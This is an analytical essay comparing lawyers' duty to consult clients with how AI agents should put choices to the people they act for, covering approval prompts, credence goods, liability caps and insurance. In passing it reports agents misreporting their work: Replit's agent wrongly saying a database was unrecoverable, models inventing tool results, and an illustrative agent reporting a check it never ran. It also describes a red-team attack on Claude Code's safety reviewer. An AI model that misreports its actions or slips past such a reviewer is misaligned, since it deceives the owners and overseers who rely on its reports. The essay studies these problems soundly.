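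If waiting until morning did almost no harm in 95 out of 100 such cases, the exception for agents should be about as narrow as the one for lawyers. If waiting regularly lost users a sale or left systems broken overnight, developers would have good reason to widen the exception, at least for actions that can be undone. How often waiting does harm will probably differ by trade. Someone moving customer records can nearly always wait, while a firm that defends computer networks may need its agents to act within seconds several times a week.

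A state bar's ethics committee could settle the narrower legal question sooner. Lawyers who use AI agents are still bound by Rule 1.4, and one could ask the committee whether an agent's speed counts as an exigency when it accepts a change to a draft contract overnight. The text of the comment suggests that it does not, unless the other side would have withdrawn by morning.

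## Whether principals can judge the technical choices put to them

Even if an agent waits until its principal is awake, the principal may not understand the question. The owner of a firm that sells ovens and dishwashers, for example, may know little about encryption keys. Lawyers' clients often know just as little about the law. The professional rules deal with this partly by recognising that clients usually defer to lawyers on some subjects and lawyers to clients on others.

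### Who defers to whom

Under the comment to Model Rule 1.2, clients normally defer to their lawyer's "special knowledge and skill" on technical, legal and tactical matters, and lawyers defer to the client on expense and harm to third persons. The division follows what each knows. A lawyer can better judge whether a motion will succeed, while the client knows whether it is worth $8,000 and whether she would mind bankrupting a former business partner. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) limits the client's say over third persons by adding a comment that lawyers should reject requests to use abusive tactics.

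The Kansas Supreme Court's comments keep an older version, in which the lawyer "should assume responsibility" for technical and legal tactical issues. This was the ABA's original wording, according to *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, a legal commentary. The newer version only describes what clients normally do, so a client who cares about a technical point may insist on it. The same commentary interprets the current rule as forbidding a lawyer to act on a question of means without consulting the client first. That is a strict reading, given the exceptions for urgency and standing authority, but it highlights that a client who defers has usually heard that there is a choice, whereas the user of an AI agent may never learn that there was one.

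Kansas defines consultation as giving the client enough information to "appreciate the significance of the matter in question". By that standard, the owner needs to know what depends on a choice about encryption, but not how encryption works. Massachusetts lets a lawyer and client limit the service to a short telephone call, unless the call is too short to produce advice the client can rely on. A prompt that shows a single command would usually fail that test for the owner, though it might be enough for a programmer.

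### Why nobody can fully check an expert

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained the underlying problem using the example of doctors in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Patients pay for a doctor's knowledge, but a patient who knew enough to measure its value would already have it. Treatment doesn't teach them much either, because recovery is unpredictable and few people have the same serious illness often enough to learn from it. Patients therefore can't completely enforce standards of care. They give up much of their freedom of choice and rely on a general belief in doctors' ability and on the doctor's obligation to use it for them.

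Arrow distinguished not knowing how a seller makes a product from not knowing what it will do for the buyer. Most buyers know little about production but can judge a product's usefulness almost as well as the seller can, whereas patients often cannot. The owner of the catering firm doesn't need to know how the agent copies the records, but does need to know what the move will do to the business.

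Economists call services like these credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) traces the category to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, compares credence goods with goods that buyers can judge more easily. Drivers know what petrol is before they buy it, shoppers can inspect clothes, and drinkers learn what a wine is like by drinking it. But someone whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

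Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three things that can go wrong. The overnight examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | At the garage | In the overnight move | Could the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The mechanic makes a small repair when the car needs a large one | The agent makes a backup but never tests whether it works | Perhaps only when the firm needs the backup |
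| Overtreatment | The mechanic replaces an engine that needed adjusting | The agent buys a hosting plan meant for a much larger firm | Probably not without outside advice |
| Overcharging | The mechanic bills for a part that is still in the car | The agent reports a check that it never ran | Yes, if someone compares the report with the log |

Experts seem to treat better-informed people differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

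A car owner can ask the mechanic to return the old part, which proves that it was replaced and may show whether it was broken. An AI agent's log would show that the agent bought a larger hosting plan, but not whether the firm needed it. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that nobody profits from the drugs they prescribe. For the same reason, a firm should want an agent that earns nothing from the hosting company it recommends.

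Markets for credence goods often work better than economic theory predicts, partly because experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) leaves open whether people will trust AI experts as readily, and whether those experts will stay honest when cheating is profitable. It also notes that companies could disclose the objective they give an AI expert, which might help buyers judge its intentions. However, disclosure would not prove that the trained model pursues that objective.

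### When a technical choice decides an objective

So far, the owner is in much the same position as a patient or a lawyer's client. The main differences with AI agents are that a choice that looks technical more often decides something the principal cares about, and that this is easier to miss.

Suppose the new hosting company's order form offers two settings for encryption keys, which it might label "provider-managed" and "customer-managed". Under the first, the host keeps the key, so its staff could in principle read the names, addresses and order histories of the firm's customers, but the host can restore access if the firm loses its password. Under the second, only the firm has the key, so the host's staff can't read the stored records, but if the firm loses the key, nobody can read them.

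Choosing arbitration over court can look like a question of procedure, but it may determine whether a client's customers read about the dispute. An experienced lawyer will probably raise that, because earlier clients have cared about publicity. An agent that handles hosting, supplier contracts and accounts in the same night has no settled professional custom that covers all three.

The comment can still help the agent decide which technical choices to put to the owner. The agent could check whether the options differ in cost or in their effect on other people, the two subjects the comment leaves to the client. It could also check whether they differ in who can see or control the firm's information, and in whether the owner can reverse the choice later. The options for the order of copying the records differ in none of these ways, so the agent can choose alone. The options for the encryption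 key differ in at least two, so the agent should consult the owner.

### What programmers allowed

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counted 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent who allowed every command starting with the name of an interpreter, such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

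Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent with permission to run anything through it can write a short program that deletes a folder or sends its contents elsewhere, and then run it without asking. A user who clicked through this permission to stop questions about routine tests has allowed far more than tests.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48 in every 100 active users had an extremely broad rule, which would be nearly everyone who had written one. In the second, about 24 in every 100 did. Either way, a large minority had given standing authority with hardly any limits.

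The figures do not show how many of these users misunderstood what they were allowing. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and most people who do that presumably know what they are doing. Some users with a Python rule may have accepted the same risk for convenience. But people who use the command-line version are mostly comfortable with typed commands, and the catering firm's owner would be much less likely than they are to see that a rule mentioning only Python allows almost everything.

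### Agents that bargained for Anthropic's employees

A principal might still judge an agent by its results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence from an experiment in which 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then negotiated with one another on Slack without going back to the employees for approval. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

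Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time. The employees did not know about the difference. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

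The employees' ratings barely reflected this. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the four sets of deals their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher.

That ranking is in the expected direction, but the group was too small to show much more. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. People can also like a set of deals for reasons other than price, such as getting a book they wanted. The average fairness score could hide unfair deals if some favoured one side and some the other. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents and had little at stake.

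The experiment therefore does not prove that people cannot judge their agents, but it makes it plausible that they overlook a gap of two or three dollars on a twelve-dollar item, even when they can compare several outcomes. Most principals see only one outcome. The catering firm's owner will see the price at which a supplier renewed, but not the price a better agent would have got.

Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, the instruction made no clear difference. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he could have prevented with a one-word answer and no knowledge of negotiation. In this small experiment, the principals had useful input on prices and what they wanted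 but little to add about tactics, which roughly matches the division between client and lawyer in the comment to Rule 1.2.

### How developers read plans

A plan could give the principal a better view than a finished result, and users send back 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. But they may be reading a plan mainly for its aims. Mitchell and colleagues noted that even experienced developers tend to take a plan on trust. For example, a plan to "move the records, verify them and remove the old copy" is clear and sensible, but it leaves out how the agent will verify the records. A reader who relies on the plan instead of checking the work won't find out.

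Even skilled professionals can misjudge the technical choices put to them. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Developers who supervise agents can become less familiar with the code they have to review. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested missed most of the hidden defects, usually while feeling confident.

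These findings concern how people check plans and code for mistakes. A plan can still be a good way to ask about goals. The owner who reads "remove the old copy" may remember that the accountant needs last year's orders, which the agent could not have known.

### Rewriting a request

The agent can often help by asking about a command's effects instead of the command itself. For example, programmers who work together using Git, a version control system, keep a shared copy of their code and its history. An ordinary `git push` sends one person's version to the shared copy, but Git normally refuses if the shared copy contains work that the person's version lacks. `git push --force` replaces the shared history anyway, which removes that work from it.

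Suppose the catering firm's agent has updated the online shop so that it uses the new host. A freelance developer, Dana, also works on the shop. The agent wants to run `git push --force origin main`, and an ordinary approval prompt would show the owner those words and two buttons. The request could instead read:

> Should the agent replace the shared copy of your online shop's code with its own version? The shared copy would lose three changes that Dana made on Tuesday, including a correction to the delivery charges. Dana may have them on her own computer, but nobody has checked. Combining the two versions would take about twenty minutes and keep her changes. You can also wait until you have spoken to her.

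To write this, the agent has to find out several things that the command does not contain.

| What the owner needs to know | How the agent can find out |
|---|---|
| What the command would remove | Download the latest shared history and compare it with its own |
| Whose work it is | Read the names and dates recorded with each change |
| Whether anyone could restore it | Look for another copy, or ask Dana |
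| Whether there is a safer way | Try combining the two versions in a separate folder |

Once the agent has these facts, it may not need to ask. Combining the versions takes twenty minutes and loses nothing, so the agent could do that and report it in the morning. It would need the owner only if the versions conflicted. For example, if Dana had set the delivery charge at $15 and the agent's version had $12, the agent should ask how much customers ought to pay for delivery, a question the owner can answer without knowing Git.

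The owner may also know something that changes the answer but that the agent couldn't learn from the code. Perhaps Dana's contract ended badly on Monday, and the owner wants to know why she was still changing the shop on Tuesday.

This kind of request takes longer to read. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took longer when prompts explained more, so an agent can't use it for hundreds of actions a night. Some choices are also hard to explain in terms the owner can judge. If two encryption methods differ only in a tiny chance that someone will break one of them within twenty years, describing that consequence doesn't help the owner decide. The agent should make the choice itself, as a lawyer would choose between two equally good precedents.

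### Who checks the explanation

The agent that proposes the command also writes the explanation. If it compared its version with an outdated copy of the shared history, it could wrongly report that nothing would disappear, and the owner would approve in good faith. Replit's agent made a similar mistake when it told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database. The raw command at least shows accurately what will run, and a programmer could investigate it, but the owner can't investigate either the command or the explanation.

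A readable explanation may even make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite a finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. A principal could therefore be less likely to question a false statement in plain English than a hard-to-read line of code.

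The usual remedy is a second adviser. Under the Kansas Supreme Court's comments, a lawyer may sometimes need to advise a client to consult another lawyer. A client with independent advice needs less explanation from the first lawyer, and courts should generally assume that the client gave informed consent. Arrow, crediting the economist Francis Bator, noted that additional opinions can give patients some protection, "at a price". In some of the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer review, customers spend too much on repeated diagnosis.

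A second opinion could be much cheaper and faster for AI agents. Dana might charge $100 to look at the problem and not be free until Thursday, while a second model could compare the two histories in about a minute. The second model has to look at the histories itself, though. If it reads only the first agent's message, it can judge whether the message is clear and consistent, but it will miss the outdated copy, as the owner did.

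There is some evidence that direct access to the facts helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated reviewer with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it missing facts about the agent's surroundings. On new attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the attacks were artificial, Anthropic helped to run the pilot, and the reviewer blocks actions instead of advising anyone.

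If a second adviser disagrees with the first, an owner who cannot judge one expert will struggle to choose between two. The disagreement is still useful, because it gives the owner a reason to hold off on approving anything permanent and to spend $100 on a call to Dana. The second adviser should be a different model from the first, as Blycha and colleagues suggest for their learned check, because otherwise agreement between the two would not mean much.

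On balance, a second AI adviser mostly answers the objection when the explanation rests on facts that software can look up, such as which changes would be lost, what a contract costs or where the servers are. It helps much less with predictions, such as whether the cheaper host will still be in business in three years. For those, the owner needs either a person with relevant experience or a choice that is easy to reverse. Asking the second adviser what the explanation leaves out would also give some protection against a misleading first agent, since an explanation can deceive without containing anything false.

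### An experiment on technical requests

Researchers could test this with people who run small businesses and do not write code. They would collect real requests from agents and show each participant one of three versions at random: the raw command, a question about consequences written by the agent, or that question as corrected by a second model with its own access to the facts. An expert would then explain each choice at length, and the participants would decide again. The best version is the one for which participants' quick first decisions most often match their later ones.

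The researchers should include some explanations that misstate or omit a fact, and measure how often people approve them and how often the second model catches the error. They should also have a competent expert decide for each participant without asking. If the expert's decisions matched the participants' considered answers 95 per cent of the time, most technical questions would not be worth the interruption. If the mismatches were mainly on questions about expense, privacy and other people, agents should keep asking those questions and decide the rest alone.

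A larger version of the marketplace experiment could test whether comparisons help people judge their agents. It would need several hundred people from outside the AI industry, dealing with sums that matter to them. After each deal, the researchers could show half of the participants the price another agent got for a similar item. If only that half could tell a good agent from a poor one, people would need comparisons more than explanations.

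## What stands behind the duty when the agent has no licence and cannot be sued

An owner who cannot judge a technical choice can still sensibly approve it if someone competent has checked it and will pay for a mistake. Clients depend on this when they follow a lawyer's advice. Suppose the catering firm's agent tells the owner that the new copy of the customer records is complete, the owner agrees to delete the old one, and half the customers turn out to be missing. If a lawyer had been equally careless, the owner could complain to a regulator and sue. Neither would work against the agent, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages.

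### What backs a lawyer's duty to consult

Every state requires lawyers to study law and show good character before they can practise, and nearly all require a bar examination (Levin 2020, *The Politics of Lawyer Regulation*). Lawyers must then work competently under Model Rule 1.1. The state's highest court can usually reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks the rules, even if the client lost nothing. For example, a lawyer who settles a case without asking the client can face discipline even if the settlement was good.

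Discipline rarely compensates the client, who normally has to sue for malpractice to recover money. The client must show that the lawyer was careless and that careful work would have led to a better result. A breach of Rule 1.4 does not by itself give the client a right to sue, though a court may accept it as evidence of carelessness. For example, a client who was never told about a $50,000 settlement offer and then won $80,000 at trial has good grounds to complain to the regulator, but probably has no malpractice claim.

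Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from making an agreement that limits future malpractice liability unless a separate lawyer represents the client in making it. The official comment explains that such agreements would probably weaken the lawyer's work, and that many clients cannot judge what they are giving up before a dispute arises. California bans these agreements even when the client has a separate lawyer.

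### How often that backing fails

A successful claim is worth little if the lawyer cannot pay. Levin found in 2020 that only Oregon and Idaho required lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, whereas England, Canada and Australia all did. Most American lawyers in private practice buy it anyway, with the share ranging from about 80 per cent in Arizona and Michigan to 94 per cent in South Dakota. Solo practitioners are the main exception. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commissions 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 87.3 per cent of the state's private practitioners reported having cover, but only 63.2 per cent of solo practitioners did.

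Clients of an uninsured lawyer often cannot sue that lawyer. Many can afford to sue only if a new lawyer takes the case for a share of the winnings, and Levin explains that few lawyers will do so if there is no insurance to collect from. Seven states required uninsured lawyers to warn their clients in writing, and nine others published lawyers' insurance status online. Levin thinks neither method protects clients much, because those who read the warning are unlikely to understand it or to feel able to change lawyers.

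Oregon shows that a stricter system is possible. Its lawyers have bought their basic cover from a single fund since 1978, and the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are* says that licensed paralegals, whom the state began to allow in 2023, must do the same. Bloomberg Law's *Avoiding Accountability*, written soon after Idaho's requirement took effect in 2018, put the Oregon charge at $3,300 a year for $300,000 of cover, whatever a lawyer's record. Other states have resisted making cover compulsory. The Washington State Bar Association's *Mandatory Malpractice Insurance Task Force* (2024) records that the bar's president opposed such a proposal in 2020 on behalf of its board.

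Illinois relies partly on training. Its regulator, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), runs a four-hour course in managing a law office that uninsured private practitioners must take. According to the ARDC, 4,968 completed it in 2025. The ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) attributes many conduct problems to poor office management, ill health or the pressures of practice rather than intentional wrongdoing. The course may well help a lawyer who forgets to return calls, but it does not compensate a client who has already lost money.

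Malpractice claims are seldom about consultation alone. NWSidebar's *Risk Management by the Numbers* (2020) reports an American Bar Association (ABA) study in which about half of claims came from errors of law and over a third from administrative or client-relations errors. The *2024 Annual Claims Report* (2024) from LMICK, which insures Kentucky lawyers, breaks ABA figures down further. Failure to obtain the client's consent accounted for 5.61 per cent of claims and failure to follow instructions for 9.09 per cent, together about one claim in seven. LMICK's own share was lower, between 4 and 8 per cent in each year from 2021 to 2023. Some of the legal errors may also have involved a poor explanation, but insurers would file those under other categories.

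These figures come from insurers, so they leave out uninsured lawyers. That matters because firms of five or fewer lawyers, the group most likely to lack cover, faced over 65 per cent of claims between 2012 and 2015 (Minnesota State Bar Association, *Practicing Law Without Liability Insurance*, 2019). A newer ABA study covers 2020 to 2023 but mostly omits the largest firms, according to Bovitz (2025) in *Quandaries & Quagmires*.

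Failure to communicate is also one of the most common complaints clients make to regulators, although most complaints of any kind end without a sanction. A lawyer's duty to consult is therefore enforced, but unevenly. Enforcement is strongest when the lawyer has insurance and the client can prove a loss, and fairly weak when the client only wanted a say in the decision.

### Why the agent cannot answer for its mistakes

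Kolt explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent or a principal. An AI agent lacks legal capacity, so it cannot owe the owner a duty, and a court cannot order it to pay. Fines or the loss of a licence would not deter it either, for the reasons Kolt gave about enforcement.

Customers can sue a company, even though it is not a human being, because it owns property and has directors who care what happens to it. Some scholars have suggested making AI programs legal persons with assets of their own. If every agent came with a $50,000 fund, an injured user would at least have something to claim. But the developer would have to provide the money, and it might then argue that its responsibility ended at $50,000. Insurance could compensate the user without creating a new legal person.

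The protection behind the duty depends on which people and companies are legally responsible for the agent. A large developer could pay far more in damages than a solo lawyer, if the law and the contract required it to. Outsiders who lose money because of the agent have to seek compensation from different sources than the owner who relied on it.

### Who answers to outsiders

If the agent accepts the three-year commitment with apparent authority to do so, the supplier can probably hold the catering firm to it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two firms' software can form a contract even if nobody at either firm reviewed it.

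Businesses have also had to stand by what their software told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who ran an online business with AI tools. When the tools quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, absorbed the cost and kept testing the software.

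Liability is harder to assign if the agent injures somebody or damages property. One company may train the model, another may build a product on it and a third may use it, which Kolt calls the problem of many hands. Each can blame the others or the computer. Ordinary agency law could make this worse, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, so a firm that supervised its agent less could be less liable.

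Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and argue that someone else, including the user, was partly at fault.

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. In the overnight job, the developer could most easily have prevented the loss if the agent ignored an instruction to keep the old records for a month, but the owner could have if they had written "delete the old copy when you finish". The answer is less clear if the hosting company's software wrongly reported a complete transfer, because the host caused the error but a careful developer would have made the agent count the records itself.

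Kolt also looks to the Restatement's rule on negligent selection, training and supervision, which a court or legislature could extend to those who build and deploy agents. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing legal processes cannot manage the risks of AI agents, but they do not accept unpredictability as an excuse. In their view, the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it happens need not be, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice. On that reasoning, a firm that gives an agent access to its only copy of a database would struggle to argue, after the Replit case, that it could not have foreseen the loss of the data.

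Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would avoid the argument about foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether it should apply to those who deploy agents, and warn that firms would hesitate to use agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Some plaintiffs sue the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI screening software was the employers' agent under discrimination law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to Blycha and colleagues, that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could change how developers behave, but it will not necessarily compensate someone whose agent made a bad deal.

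### What the owner can recover

The contract is the owner's first obstacle to recovering losses. OpenAI's consumer terms in force during 2025 limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's terms set the same limit but counted only six months of payments, and they made users responsible for actions the service took for them. Unless the law overrode these terms, a person paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

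Business contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees. If the catering firm pays $200 a month and spends $30,000 rebuilding its customer records, it might recover $2,400. A lawyer who charged $2,400 and negligently caused the same loss would owe the full $30,000. Rule 1.8(h) would not let the lawyer impose the cap unless the firm had independent legal advice. The official comment gives as one reason that many clients cannot judge such a limit before a dispute arises. That reason applies just as well to software, because a user who clicks through the terms knows even less about what may go wrong.

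Courts do not always enforce contractual caps on liability, particularly after a physical injury, and in some states after gross negligence. American product liability law could also help a person injured by a defective agent, although courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot's design to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. But American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial loss, such as the loss from a bad contract.

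The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect, even if it was not careless, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of these if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to learn after release, which matters for an agent that changes with use.

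The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. The national versions should be similar, because the directive mostly forbids stricter or more lenient rules. States can still differ on whether a manufacturer may escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

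The catering firm would gain almost nothing from the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, property used exclusively for such purposes, and purely financial loss. If the same agent wiped the owner's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them. If it wiped the customer records or gave up the claim for damaged goods, the firm would have to rely on its contract.

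Another proposed directive would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. The new directive is weakest for the decisions on which lawyers most need to consult, such as whether to settle, because those decisions mainly cause financial loss.

### When a click moves the blame

A client's consent to a decision does not generally excuse a lawyer who gave negligent advice about it. In *Grayson v. Wofsey, Rosen, Kweskin & Kuriansky* (1994), a woman had accepted a divorce settlement on her lawyers' advice, and a court had approved it. She later sued the lawyers for failing to value the couple's property properly. The jury awarded her $1.5 million, and Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

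Most courts separate a client's decision to accept a risk from the quality of the advice about it, but not all do. In 1991 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court barred clients who had agreed to a settlement from suing their lawyers over it unless they alleged fraud. Many states also allow a client's own carelessness to reduce the damages.

An approval prompt can blur the line between consenting to an action and taking responsibility for the checks behind it. The owner who clicked "approve" on the deletion agreed that the firm no longer needed the old copy, but did not and could not check whether the new copy was complete. Yet the developer can point to the click, and to terms that make the user responsible for what the agent does. A confirmation step can also protect a firm under the electronic transactions law. A consumer who types 100 instead of 10 when buying from a firm's automated system can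 sometimes cancel the order, but not if the system first gave the consumer a chance to correct the mistake.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the general pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there thought a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.

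A later case fits the idea better. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The investigators criticised Vasquez and Uber's poor safety management. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

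Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job, but her case shows how responsibility can fall on the person assigned to catch a machine's mistakes even when the employer designed that task badly. Someone who answers hundreds of approval prompts is in a similar position, and approval fatigue makes them likely to miss a mistake.

Supporters of recorded approvals would reply that the records improve accountability. Without them, a firm may be unable to find out who allowed a payment, and everyone involved can deny having done so. Blycha and colleagues' legal interlock records who approved each act for this reason. People may also read more carefully if they know they might have to explain a decision, as they do when signing a paper document.

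An approval record can protect the user too. If it contains the exact text of the prompt, the time the person took and the number of requests that came before it, it may show that nobody could have made a real decision. The record of 673 complaints in one day helped Daniel Bock in that way. A record that contains only a name and the word "approved" will mostly help the developer. The user must also be able to get the record. Under the new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, but only in cases the directive covers.

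A fair division of losses would depend on what each side could know. The owner who approves a 14 per cent price rise after reading an accurate summary should bear the loss if the deal proves bad. If the summary left out the three-year commitment, the developer should bear at least part of the loss. The law divides losses between lawyers and clients in roughly this way, but the contracts above do not.

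### Attempts to supply the missing backing

Desai and Riedl would rely less on penalties and more on the software through which agents act. Agents buy, pay and delete by sending requests to other companies' systems, which can reject those requests. For instance, a hosting company could keep every deleted file for thirty days, whatever an agent requested, so the owner would need no compensation for a hasty deletion. But a hosting company cannot reverse a settlement, so someone would still have to pay for some losses.

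Insurers have begun to cover part of the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected and causes a loss. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in San Francisco began to combine insurance for AI agents with an audit against a safety standard it had helped write. The audit acts a little like a licence, since an agent that fails it may not get cover.

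Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Caution is understandable, because a faulty update to a popular agent could affect ten thousand firms on the same night, whereas a lawyer's missed deadline affects one client. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. A policy may pay only if a person approved the action, which would give firms a reason to have people approve actions they have no time to consider.

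England offers a more complete model. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software writes reminders, formal demands and court documents for a few pounds each. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, founded the firm with the physicist Daniel Long.

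The regulator said the system would take a step only with the client's approval and would not propose case law, an area where language models often invent sources. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same kind of insurance as other law firms, with cover of at least £2 million for any one claim. Young said at the outset that he would check all the output himself and later check only samples.

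Garfield's clients approve each step without becoming responsible for its legal quality. If a client approves a claim form that names the wrong company because the software misread an invoice, the firm may still have to pay. Clients can manage the approvals because a small debt claim involves perhaps half a dozen steps over several months. A firm could not ask clients to approve every step of an agent that takes several hundred actions in a night, but it could still keep an accountable solicitor and insurance.

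American regulators have also placed responsibility on the lawyer, without licensing the software. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) concludes that "the lawyer—not the tool—is ultimately responsible". It cites Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer whom Colorado disciplined after he filed a motion with case citations that an AI tool had invented. When the judge asked about the citations, Crabill blamed a legal intern. His case shows that a lawyer can blame a nearby human for a software error, but that a regulator can still trace responsibility to the licence holder.

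The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with agents directly, at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Lawyers may not let an agent give legal advice, make substantive legal determinations or send client information outside the firm without human review. They must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. They must also supervise systems more closely the more autonomy those systems have, and reassess them as they change.

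The guidance also requires a lawyer to consider telling the client how the firm will use AI, especially if it materially affects decisions, and to follow any limits the client sets. The client must understand who is giving the advice. A client's agreement to the use of AI does not reduce the lawyer's responsibility for the result.

The guidance is weakest on volume. Lawyers must review and approve "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and a lawyer who runs ten agents will face as many requests as any other user would. The guidance does not explain how to review a thousand outputs well. But the lawyer approving them is paid to understand them, and risks losing a licence or facing a malpractice claim for approving them carelessly. The catering firm's owner has no such professional between them and the agent. For moving customer records, the nearest equivalent would be an IT contractor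 who used the agent, checked its work and accepted liability for it in the contract.

### How to find out where the blame goes

A court could settle part of this by deciding whether a recorded approval shifts a loss to a user who could not have seen the defect. Few such cases are likely to reach judgment, because liability caps make them hardly worth bringing and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration. Insurers could provide evidence sooner by publishing anonymised figures on claims involving AI agents, including whether a person approved the action, what the approval prompt showed and who finally paid. Researchers could then see how often the user bore the loss.

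Researchers could also test the moral crumple zone with mock jurors. Each juror would read about the same lost customer records in one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the owner approved nothing, approved a bare command, or approved the command after a clear and accurate warning. The jurors would then divide the blame between owner and developer. If they blamed the owner about equally after the bare command and after the clear warning, approval alone would be shifting the blame, and developers would have little legal reason to write better prompts. If they blamed the owner much more after the clear warning, a good explanation would protect the developer as well as the user.
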